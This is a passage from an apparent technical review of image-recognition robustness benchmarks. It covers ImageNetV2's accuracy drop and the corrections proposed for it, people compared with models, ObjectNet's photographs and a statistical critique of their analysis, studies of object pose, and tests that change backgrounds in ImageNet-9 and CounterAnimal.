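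This last figure depends most on modelling choices. The group got similar results with fewer than half the votes and with more than four times as many parameters, which supports the figure, though neither test would reveal an error shared by all versions of the model. The order of magnitude still seems fairly safe, because the simplest estimate already removes half of the gap without assuming the shape of any curve.

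The correction also weakens part of the case against overfitting. It lowers the slope of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Gains on ImageNet still carry over about one for one, so there is no sign that years of tuning produced illusory progress. But there is no longer evidence that better models gain more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and a slope slightly below 1 is within the margin of error.

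### What the remainder may contain

Some of the 3.6 points may come from further bias in the votes. Some workers tick more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show, and the model does not include this noise. Engstrom and colleagues expect that including it would explain more of the gap.

The workers' standards may also have changed between the original collection and the repeat. The original workers accepted the validation pictures, which also scored well with recent workers in the remeasurement. ImageNetV2 pictures had to satisfy only recent workers, and some might have failed the earlier standard. If so, the validation set would be easier in a way that recent votes don't measure. Too little information about the original vote survives to correct for this.

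The remainder may also include overfitting to the validation set that lowers every model's score by a similar amount, and real differences between the two collections of photographs. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these. Their correction also doesn't show that classifiers had a good reason to get pictures with low selection frequencies wrong. These pictures are still real photographs, usually with defensible labels.

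### Multi-label accuracy

The ordinary ImageNet test would be unfair to people because it accepts only one label per picture. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a wedding party in front of a picket fence. The official label is "picket fence", although "groom", "gown" and "bow tie" are also classes and are in the foreground. Some classes also overlap. "Tusker" covers any animal with visible tusks, so it fits many pictures labelled "African elephant". Other pictures don't show enough to determine the right label, such as a stretch of water that could be a lake or the sea.

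Top-1 accuracy counts a correct answer such as "groom" as an error if the picture is labeled with a different class. Top-5 accuracy is too lenient for similar classes. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a model can be marked right on any turtle picture by guessing all five, even if it can't tell them apart. Multi-label accuracy avoids both problems. Each picture has a set of correct labels, and the model's single answer counts as right if it is in the set.

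To build these sets, three members of the group spent three months reviewing 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 existing models had made for 40,683 pictures. About half of the pictures came from the validation set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2. In this first round, 18.2% of the validation pictures had more than one correct label. The typical model's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

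### Five people on both sets

All five people who took the test were members of the research team. They practised on validation pictures that were not in the test, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 classes. A dog show judge helped with difficult breeds.

For the test, Shankar and colleagues mixed 1,000 validation pictures with 1,000 from ImageNetV2. Each person labelled all 2,000, using only the guide and 100 training pictures per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per picture. The team then reviewed the people's answers alongside answers from models, without seeing the source of each answer.

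The table compares them with three models. AdvProp is a large network trained partly on adversarial examples, and FixRes is a network that was trained on a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. Rounding shifts some gaps by 0.1.

| Person or model | ImageNet (multi-label, %) | ImageNetV2 (multi-label, %) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
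| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

With 1,000 pictures from each set, chance alone could change the difference between two scores near 96% by about 1.7 points either way. The experiment therefore can't rule out that people lose a point or two on ImageNetV2, but it does rule out a loss as large as FixRes's for most of them. Scores close to 100% don't fully explain why people lose less. Person A is less accurate than AdvProp on ImageNet (91.9% against 93.6%), but loses 0.8 points on ImageNetV2 where AdvProp loses 5.3.

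People and models also misclassify different images. Nine of the ten images that all five people misclassified showed dogs, and the other showed a monkey. Of the 27 that all 72 models misclassified, 19 showed objects. On the 590 object classes, person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while the FixRes model's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

These results call for caution, partly because three of the five had reviewed the test pictures during the first round of labelling. They waited at least six months before training again, and the two who had never seen the pictures had the same small gaps, so memory probably doesn't explain them. The five also helped decide which answers were correct, so a misconception they all shared could count as correct. That would raise their scores, but it should do so on both sets. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues note in *The Impact of the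 Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) that the group didn't specify which version of ImageNetV2 it sampled. If the sample included pictures from the two easier versions, the models' gaps would be too small to compare with those on MatchedFrequency.

### Whether the two findings are compatible

Engstrom and colleagues found that ImageNetV2 has more pictures that people hesitate to accept than the original test set, while Shankar and colleagues found that people label both sets equally accurately. The people in the two studies worked under very different conditions. The crowd workers had no special training, saw 48 pictures at once and received a few cents for the whole grid. The five trained labelers had example pictures to compare and could spend as long as they wanted on each picture, in one case 40 minutes. Some crowd workers might overlook a small bird behind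 branches that the trained labelers could still identify correctly.

The crowd votes suggest that hurried people also do worse on ImageNetV2, since workers endorsed the label in 85.2% of votes on validation pictures and 80.7% on ImageNetV2. This isn't accuracy in the usual sense, because the workers answered yes or no about one given class, but it shows that the new pictures are less obvious at a glance. There is also a faint sign of this among the trained people, whose median time was a minute or less for 756 of the 1,000 validation pictures and 714 of the 1,000 from ImageNetV2. Shankar and colleagues did not test untrained people, so their experiment doesn't show whether quick, casual labelling would produce a drop like the models'.

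The findings seem compatible. The noisy matching explains why ImageNetV2 contains more difficult pictures than its makers intended, and the human results show that most of these pictures contain enough information for a correct answer. The corrected gap of about 4 points is the better measure of whether ImageNet scores hold up on an equally difficult new sample. The 5 to 8 points that models lose under multi-label accuracy are more useful for judging whether classifiers can cope with slightly harder photographs, as people can.

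The two corrections probably overlap, so it would be a mistake to subtract both from the original drop. For example, the picket fence behind the wedding party is likely to get few votes as a picket fence, and a model is also likely to get that image wrong under top-1 scoring. For ResNet-50, multi-label scoring reduces the gap from 12.8 points to 8.4, and the correction for selection frequency removes about 8 points on average, so subtracting both would leave almost nothing. Neither group applied both corrections to the same data.

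### Several correct labels, and wrong ones

Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the drop to single-label scoring. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures have more than one correct label, against 16% of validation pictures. They tested 315 models and found gaps in top-1 accuracy of 6 to 14 points between the two sets. When they accepted any correct label, the gaps ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models had a gap below 1 point.

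The comparison has a serious weakness because the labels for the two sets come from different relabelling projects with different procedures. The ImageNetV2 labels are from an earlier paper by Anzaku and others, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which found two labels on 23.85% of the pictures and more than two on another 24.03%. If one project accepts more labels per picture, models will score higher on that set without recognising anything better. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes multi-label evaluation as permissive because a prediction counts as correct if it matches any one of the valid labels.

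When the same people labelled both sets, the difference was much smaller. Anzaku and colleagues cite Shankar and colleagues' finding that, in samples of 1,000 pictures, 30.0% of ImageNet pictures and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 pictures had more than one label. Even if a model got the official label wrong on every additional multi-label picture and right on all the pictures they replaced, this difference would lower its top-1 accuracy by only 4.4 points. Anzaku and colleagues also found that a difference between the sets remained among pictures with the same number of labels. Their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 is therefore too strong, although they are right that top-1 accuracy exaggerates the drop.

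Some of ImageNetV2's official labels are wrong, despite its makers' 33 rounds of review. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) checked the labels of pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong against human relabellings. Of the 726 such pictures in ImageNetV2, 67% had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the 1,892 in the ImageNet validation set.

Mislabelled pictures that all 66 classifiers get wrong make up about 4.8% of ImageNetV2 and about 2.3% of the validation set, so they would account for about 2.5 points of each classifier's top-1 gap. This estimate is rough because different people relabelled the two sets under different rules, and it leaves out mislabelled pictures for which some classifiers happened to give the official label. Most of these points probably belong to the part of the gap that selection frequency already explains, since workers tend not to tick a picture whose label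 is wrong.

Wrong labels can't explain the contrast between people and models. Shankar and colleagues judged each answer against the picture itself, and the models' accuracy still fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. Guo also found pictures that are hard to classify even though their labels are correct. He took the ImageNetV2 pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 265 whose labels he could verify. A separate group of 36 models, some with far more training data, got only 45% of them right.

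It is less clear why such pictures are hard for classifiers. Recht and colleagues suggested small objects, unusual poses, and colour effects such as sepia as possible causes. Selection frequency can't separate these causes, and a model's overall score can't either, because they all vary together in ImageNetV2.

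## ObjectNet: household objects photographed at assigned angles and places

For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph objects in their own homes and randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera position, all of which vary freely in ImageNetV2. Classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs, more than three times the drop on ImageNetV2.

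*Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would crouch behind a television to photograph it unless asked. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) reproduces pose labels for ImageNet pictures, which show that each category has its own typical viewpoints, depending on how adults usually encounter the object.

### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues started from 420 common household objects. They dropped 55, including beds (hard to move) and fire alarms (a safety concern). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people owned them. This left 313 classes. The choices made in matching 113 of them to ImageNet's classes affect the scores.

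A worker on Mechanical Turk saw ten object names and picked one that they had at home, or asked for ten more. The system offered rare objects more often, which kept the classes fairly even, at about 160 pictures each. The worker's phone showed a plain box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation turned the box from the object's usual position to the assigned one. Workers didn't see an example picture because it might have led them all to choose similar-looking items. The worker took the object to the assigned room, posed it and lined it up with the box on the camera screen. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees.

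ObjectNet used four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom), three camera viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 object rotations. Here, "rotation" means how the object lies and "viewpoint" means where the camera is.

Barbu and colleagues received 95,824 pictures from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. About 23% of the pictures showed the object on a screen because the worker didn't own the object, 20% came from centralised workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and about 10% had the wrong background, a face or private information. Some pictures had several of these problems. The team says it removed the screen photographs because models classified them very easily. Those photographs also broke the instructions, which was reason enough to remove them, but removing them lowered the models' scores.

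The people who checked the pictures had instructions to reject only clear violations, so that the set wouldn't favour pictures that are easy for people. The assignment was less random than intended, because some objects are hard to balance on their side and the rejected pictures were not spread evenly over the rotations. People also held some objects in their hands more often than others.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to tune any model. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which makes it possible to recognise pictures that have leaked into training data. Testers remove the border just before running a classifier. The licence terms listed in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) require anyone who posts an ObjectNet picture online to leave the border on.

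### A drop of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on the 113 shared classes. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores did not close from 2012 to 2018. ResNet-152 got 29% of the pictures right. It recognised 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

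In a pilot study, seven people scored about 95% when asked which objects were present in a scene. Unlike a classifier with a single guess, they could name several objects, which gave them a better chance of including the right one. The pictures that people consistently got wrong showed either an unusual example of the object or an angle that hid most of its features.

The team also made a one-time exception to its ban on training with ObjectNet, retraining the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures from the shared classes. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 pictures per class, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64, which was half the dataset. With all 313 classes, accuracy reached only 31% with 64 pictures per class. An earlier survey had found that 8 pictures per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty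 comes from the random rooms and angles, because a network could pick up incidental features of the photographs from a few examples.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Retraining the last layer changes only how the network combines its existing features. If the network failed because the object was small, blurred or surrounded by other things, retraining that layer might not help much either. Retraining with 64 pictures per class also recovered 21 points, about half of the original drop, so the network did learn a good deal from this kind of picture.

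### How much of the breakdown is chance

The main evidence about what causes the drop in accuracy is a breakdown of ResNet-152's results by room, rotation and viewpoint. Averaging accuracy for each room would hide much of the effect of location, because a toaster may be easier to recognise in a kitchen and a pillow in a bedroom, and these differences would cancel out. Barbu and colleagues therefore ranked the rooms by accuracy separately for each class, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The best and worst settings differed by 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. The researchers interpret these differences as accounting for much of the drop.

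Ranking produces this kind of difference even if the room has no effect. Suppose a classifier recognises 29% of mugs in every room. In a limited sample, it might get 37% right in the kitchen and 22% in the bedroom by chance. For hammers, the bedroom might score higher by chance. Averaging by room would cancel out these chance differences, but averaging by rank puts the room with the highest score first in every class.

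The size of this effect is easy to estimate, although the estimate that follows is new arithmetic and not a published result. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, counted 164.4 pictures per shared class on average, or about 41 per room. If accuracy is 29% everywhere, the accuracy measured on 41 pictures has a standard deviation of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071,

or about 7 points. The largest and smallest of four independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the expected difference between the best and worst room is 2.06 × 7.1, or about 15 points. This is as large as the reported difference. With three viewpoints and about 55 pictures for each, the standard deviation is 6.1 points and the expected difference is 1.69 × 6.1, or about 10 points.

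These figures are somewhat too high because accuracy varies between classes, and chance matters less in classes where the classifier is nearly always wrong or nearly always right. If it recognised 10% of the pictures in half the classes and 48% in the other half, chance would produce a difference of about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. For rotations, the difference produced by chance depends on how the team grouped them. If the team kept all 50 separate, each class would have about three pictures per rotation, and the difference would be far above 20 points. With five or six equal groups, it would be about 20 points.

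The viewpoint difference is clearly larger than chance would produce, so camera position probably matters. The result for rooms is very weak evidence either way. A real 5-point difference between the best and worst rooms would raise the measured difference by only about one point, because independent sources of variation add as squares.

Barbu and colleagues also write that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the conditions in which the model did well. This claim has the same problem, because each class has about 14 pictures for each of the 12 combinations of room and viewpoint. Even if neither room nor viewpoint mattered, the best combination in each class would score about 20 points above the average by chance.

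Using the same pictures to choose the conditions and to measure accuracy under them is much the same mistake as checking ImageNetV2's selection frequencies with the votes that selected its pictures. Ranking the conditions on half of the pictures and measuring accuracy on the other half would easily fix this. For backgrounds, tests that replace only the background also provide cleaner evidence, such as *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which covers 35 models.

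### What else differs from ImageNet

Even with a better breakdown, the comparison between ObjectNet and ImageNet would mix several changes. ObjectNet's photographs come from phones, often in poor indoor light, and Barbu and colleagues mention that low-end cameras easily produce blurred pictures in those conditions. Workers photographed whatever mug or hammer they owned, while people who upload pictures to Flickr choose what they want others to see. The rooms and the other objects in them also differ.

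How the pictures were selected may matter even more. Workers who saw each picture with its class name voted on whether it belonged in ImageNet, whereas ObjectNet's checkers deliberately kept difficult pictures. On ImageNetV2, selecting more or less strictly among correctly labelled pictures changed accuracy by about 14 points. Nobody has measured selection frequencies for ObjectNet in the same way, but the difference in procedure could plausibly account for a similar difference in accuracy.

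Isolating the effect of the room and the angle would require the same people to photograph the same objects twice with the same phones, once in the usual place and position and once in the assigned ones.

### Cropping the pictures to the object

Barbu and colleagues describe ObjectNet as easy in some ways, with objects near the centre, little occlusion and many fairly uncluttered backgrounds. Borji disagrees, arguing that ImageNet mostly shows a single object close up, while ObjectNet shows scenes with several objects, and that a classifier trained on ImageNet isn't built to find one object among many.

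To test this, he drew a box around the labelled object in every picture from the shared classes and ran six classifiers on the whole pictures and on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed areas. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

However, his scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones. He suspects that the original team averaged each prediction over several altered copies of the picture, which he did not do. His scores on the boxes were only about 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores. He estimates that even adding 30 points to the best published scores would leave them at least 15 points below those on ImageNet.

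Cropping removes the other objects and most of the room, and it makes the labelled object larger. It also gives the classifier the object's location, which ordinary tests don't. Borji compared his cropped scores with ImageNet scores for whole pictures, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too. Clutter and framing probably explain a large share of the drop, but his result doesn't show how large.

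Cropping also helps when a network is trained and tested on the same kind of picture, so the mismatch with ImageNet's close-ups isn't the only reason it works. In the longer version of his study, *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji fine-tuned three copies of a small network on pictures of ten classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. He trained and tested one copy on whole pictures, one on the boxes around objects, and one on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. The copy that used whole pictures scored 66.9% on 300 test pictures, compared with 78% for boxes and 80.3% for cut-out objects.

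An object's size in the image probably affects recognition by itself. For *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), an operator moved real objects back and forth in front of a robot's camera. In the example sequences, a network trained on ImageNet failed mostly when the object was far away, though the object, the room and the camera stayed the same.

While drawing the boxes, Borji found ObjectNet pictures that no classifier could be expected to get right. Some had the wrong label, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Others showed an object in very dim light, mostly hidden by a hand, or recognisable only from the writing on its package. Several classes are easy to confuse, such as bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. He didn't count these cases, so their contribution to the gap is unknown. The pilot score of about 95% suggests that most pictures are recognisable, at least to people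 with unlimited viewing time.

### How long people need to see the pictures

If ObjectNet's pictures were simply harder, people should need more time to recognize them. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), a group that included four of ObjectNet's makers, tested this in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* They took 2,500 pictures from the ImageNet validation set and 2,500 from ObjectNet, all from the same 50 classes, and cropped them to the object. Workers saw each picture for one of six durations between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing, and then picked one of 50 class names. Seven workers viewed each picture at each duration, for a total of 42. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of its viewers were right.

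ImageNet and ObjectNet were about equally difficult for people, who needed only a short look to recognise most pictures in either. Given ten seconds per picture, twelve people in a laboratory got nearly everything right. Classifiers still did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and the gap was larger on pictures that people needed longer to recognise. Models from the CLIP family, which learn from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people in this respect.

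These results make it unlikely that ObjectNet's objects are unrecognisable in themselves, but they are weaker evidence about the original pictures. Cropping removed the clutter and small objects that Borji had blamed, and Mayo and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the object much easier to find. They also chose 50 dissimilar classes, so people did not have to distinguish between similar objects such as a bath towel and a dishrag.

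This comparison is better than the original because both datasets had the same cropping, classes and viewers. But the datasets still differ in their cameras, homes and choice of objects, and a classifier could be more sensitive than people to any of these differences.

### Turning the same object

Studies with computer models of objects can isolate pose, since they can show the same object upright and rotated. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) used 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a tank. They rotated each object around each of three axes in steps of two degrees, against two suitable natural backgrounds and a plain grey one. They then tested 38 networks on the resulting 27,540 pictures.

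Accuracy was 29.5 points lower on average when the object was more than 10 degrees from its upright pose. The most robust network, a large EfficientNet trained on 300 million additional pictures, lost 14.5 points, and the least robust lost 45.5. Accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees. The upright scores are somewhat inflated, because Abbas and Deny chose only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright. Still, the losses are large, and neither a change in lighting nor a change of object can explain them.

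*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people as well as models. The researchers rendered objects from 51 ImageNet classes without any background and asked people and models to choose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. The table also includes some vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words.

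| Viewer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The five classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures isn't the problem. But the averages for rotated objects are too low, because Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures that another network, an EfficientNet, had got wrong, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. On the other 51, the five classifiers averaged 80.0%, against nearly 100% for people. The researchers take EfficientNet's failure rate on unusual poses, about 14.5%, from Abbas and Deny's study. Weighting the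 two sets of pictures by that rate gives the five classifiers an average of about 76%, still more than 20 points below their score on upright objects.

People need more time to recognise rotated objects, so it is a little surprising that ObjectNet's pictures took no longer to recognise than ImageNet's in Mayo and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that many household objects, such as plates and bottles, look familiar from most angles, whereas Ollikka and colleagues deliberately chose objects that look different when turned. ImageNet's pictures may also be harder in other ways that offset their easier poses.

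The vision-language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The near-human result of Gemini 1.5 Flash shows that a model can handle these rotations. But the seven tested models' scores range from 45.8% to 97.7%, and the experiment doesn't explain why they differ.

Some studies of pose overstate its effect in the same way as ObjectNet's breakdown does. *Objaverse*, which introduces a large collection of 3D models, renders each object from 12 random orientations. It compares how often a classifier recognises an object from a random view with how often it recognises the object from at least one of the 12, and uses the second rate as a stand-in for accuracy on a typical view. A classifier with an independent 10% chance of being right on each view would be right on at least one of the 12 views 72% of the time, so the comparison would show a large difference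 even if orientation had no effect.

Networks lose less accuracy on real objects in more ordinary positions. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on about 10,000 pictures from CO3D, a collection of videos that people took while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 pictures of the same ten classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. The two sets show different objects, so this comparison is less controlled, but it suggests that networks have much less trouble with a bench seen from behind than with one seen upside down. Many of ObjectNet's 50 rotations put objects in unusual positions like the upside-down bench.

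*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined 590,400 views of 8,200 catalogue objects, along with pictures from CO3D. It found that some viewpoints make the outputs of large general-purpose vision models unstable, which significantly affects the tasks that use them. *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) tested six classifiers on generated pictures labelled for each kind of difficulty. Most had persistent trouble with viewpoint and size, among other things, even as their overall scores improved. Pose therefore seems to be a real weakness, in addition to the framing problems that Borji found.

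It may not be possible to say how many of the 40 to 45 points lost on ObjectNet come from unusual rotation and how many from poor framing. When Abbas and Deny both rotated and shrank their objects, the chance of a correct answer was roughly the chance with rotation alone times the chance with shrinking alone. Suppose a classifier gets 75% of ordinary pictures right, and keeps 70% of its correct answers under unusual rotation and 60% under poor framing. With both changes, its accuracy is 75 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 32%. Rotation lowers accuracy by 22.5 points if the framing is good, but by only 13.5 if the framing is already poor. The number of points attributed to rotation therefore depends on which change one considers first.

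## Changing only the background: ImageNet-9 and later tests

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in the room, angle, camera and choice of object all at once. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) changed only the background, by cutting the objects out of several thousand ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 percentage points.

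### How the pictures were made

Xiao and colleagues merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because they needed pictures with a box drawn around the object, and most of the original classes had too few. The resulting set, ImageNet-9, has 450 test pictures per broad class.

An algorithm called GrabCut then traced the object inside each box. The team looked through the test pictures by hand and removed the ones with bad outlines or with a lot of the old background still attached. From the rest they made several versions of each picture:

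| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with a repeated strip of the background | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a picture of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a picture of the next class on the list, so always the wrong one |

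Two more versions black out the object, one along its outline and the other with a rectangle. The team avoided filling the hole with a neural network, because the network might have learned that a gap in a picture of a flower usually contains an insect.

### The background gap

The background gap is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Images in both sets are made by pasting, which leaves rough edges and traces of the old background that may cause errors whatever the new background shows. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of this effect, which would remain if Mixed-Rand were compared with the original pictures.

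The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. The total drop splits into two parts:

96.2 − 76.3 = (96.2 − 82.3) + (82.3 − 76.3) = 13.9 + 6.0.

The background gap is 6.0 points of the 19.9-point drop. The other 13.9 points, about 70% of the drop, appear even when the new background comes from the right class. Some of that may still be a background effect, since "bird" includes penguins and a penguin pasted among branches counts as Mixed-Same. But reporting the full 19.9 points as reliance on backgrounds would greatly overstate it.

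The subtraction is imperfect. A fish cut out of blue water has a less visible edge against other blue water than against a forest, so pasting may hurt accuracy somewhat more in Mixed-Rand, which would make the gap too large. But the random draw from nine classes sometimes picks a background from the correct class, which makes the gap slightly too small.

The gap depends heavily on training. A second ResNet-50, trained only on pictures from the nine classes, scored 96.3% on the original pictures, almost exactly the same as the first, but its background gap was more than twice as large, at 14.3 points (89.9% minus 75.6%). Its accuracy fell further, to 71.2%, when the backgrounds always came from the wrong class.

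One possible reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 classes force a network to rely on the object, because two breeds of dog appear in much the same places. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training on 144 separate classes instead of nine broad ones, but the gap shrank by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. Adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed the gap. They leave the difference unexplained.

### Backgrounds alone, and the worst backgrounds

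Networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified roughly 40 to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds do carry information about the class. Part of that information comes from the editing, because the size of the covered area reveals the size of the object. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only pictures, which is a fairer baseline than 11%.

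Networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12 to 21% on backgrounds alone, which is close to chance. They seem to use the background mainly to supplement information from the object.

The paper's most quoted result is that for 87.5% of objects, the team found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead. With a single insect background, the classifier labeled 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. These are worst cases. The search could try thousands of backgrounds for each object and needed only one to succeed. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes was still right about three times out of four.

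Xiao and colleagues also estimate that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. They counted the pictures that it classified correctly in the original and incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. This estimate is too high because it includes errors caused by pasting, which the background gap was designed to exclude. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so about 12 of the 32 points were lost while the background still came from the same class.

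### Whether better classifiers rely less on backgrounds

The team tested five networks trained on ImageNet. The third row is the ResNet-50 from the example above.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Background only (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 15.7 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| 77.2 | 11.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
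| 78.5 | 20.7 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| 80.0 | 20.6 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate models extract more information from backgrounds and are also harder to mislead with them. The table supports the first claim reasonably well, but it supports the second less well. Two of the networks have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy (77.2% and 77.6%), yet one has twice the background gap of the other.

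A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both scores approach 100%, as it did for ImageNetV2. Converting the scores to logits corrects for this. The difference between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is then 0.59 for the weakest network in the table and 0.52 for the strongest, with the others between 0.37 and 0.62. For the five networks that the team trained on the nine classes, the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points as accuracy rose, but on the logit scale it stayed between 1.00 and 1.06. The paper does not report these logit differences, which were calculated for this report from its published scores. They suggest that the better networks mostly made fewer mistakes of every kind, and that their relative dependence on backgrounds changed little.

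### Pasted pictures with finer classes

ImageNet-9 is much easier than ImageNet because it has only nine broad classes. Confusing two breeds of dog, for example, does not count as an error. This is partly why a ResNet-50 with 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet scores 96.2% on ImageNet-9. The broad classes may also hide a network's reliance on more specific surroundings.

*How Far Is Too Far?* keeps the 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. Its benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines objects from 918 classes with 1,137 empty backgrounds. For each background, the researchers ranked the classes by their distance from the object that used to be there. They treated two classes as close if ten trained classifiers had similar final-layer weights for them.

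All 35 models in the study did worse as the distance grew. Top-1 accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size, position and edge visibility, which addresses one weakness of the background gap. However, distances based on WordNet or on the wording of the class names gave differently shaped curves. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, the models recognised objects from more distant classes more easily.

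With the object removed, six representative models still predicted its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. But a neural network filled the holes in these backgrounds, though with human supervision. Xiao and colleagues avoided this method because it can introduce hints about the missing object.

Two benchmarks vary other parts of the design. *Corner Cases* (2025) changes the size of the pasted object and includes a version with deliberately misleading backgrounds from classes such as snorkel, bobsled and volleyball. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) places objects from each of 33 ImageNet classes in the same set of generated settings, including water, snow, desert and indoor scenes.

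*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) leaves the object in place and adds random noise only to regions that a network uses but that aren't part of the object. For one set of loggerhead turtle pictures, this cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 23.1%, while a vision transformer (a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches) fell from 76.9% to 46.2%. This method avoids pasted edges, but noise can disrupt a network by itself, so the drop doesn't come purely from losing the background.

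All of these pictures are artificial in some way. A classifier in use is rarely given an image of an object with a hard outline in front of an unrelated scene, and it may fail on such an image for reasons that would never arise with an ordinary photograph.

### CounterAnimal: real photographs grouped by background

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used unaltered photographs instead. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested one CLIP model and, for each animal, kept the photographs with the background where it was most accurate as the "easy" group and those with the background where it was least accurate as the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs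 across 45 ImageNet classes. The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

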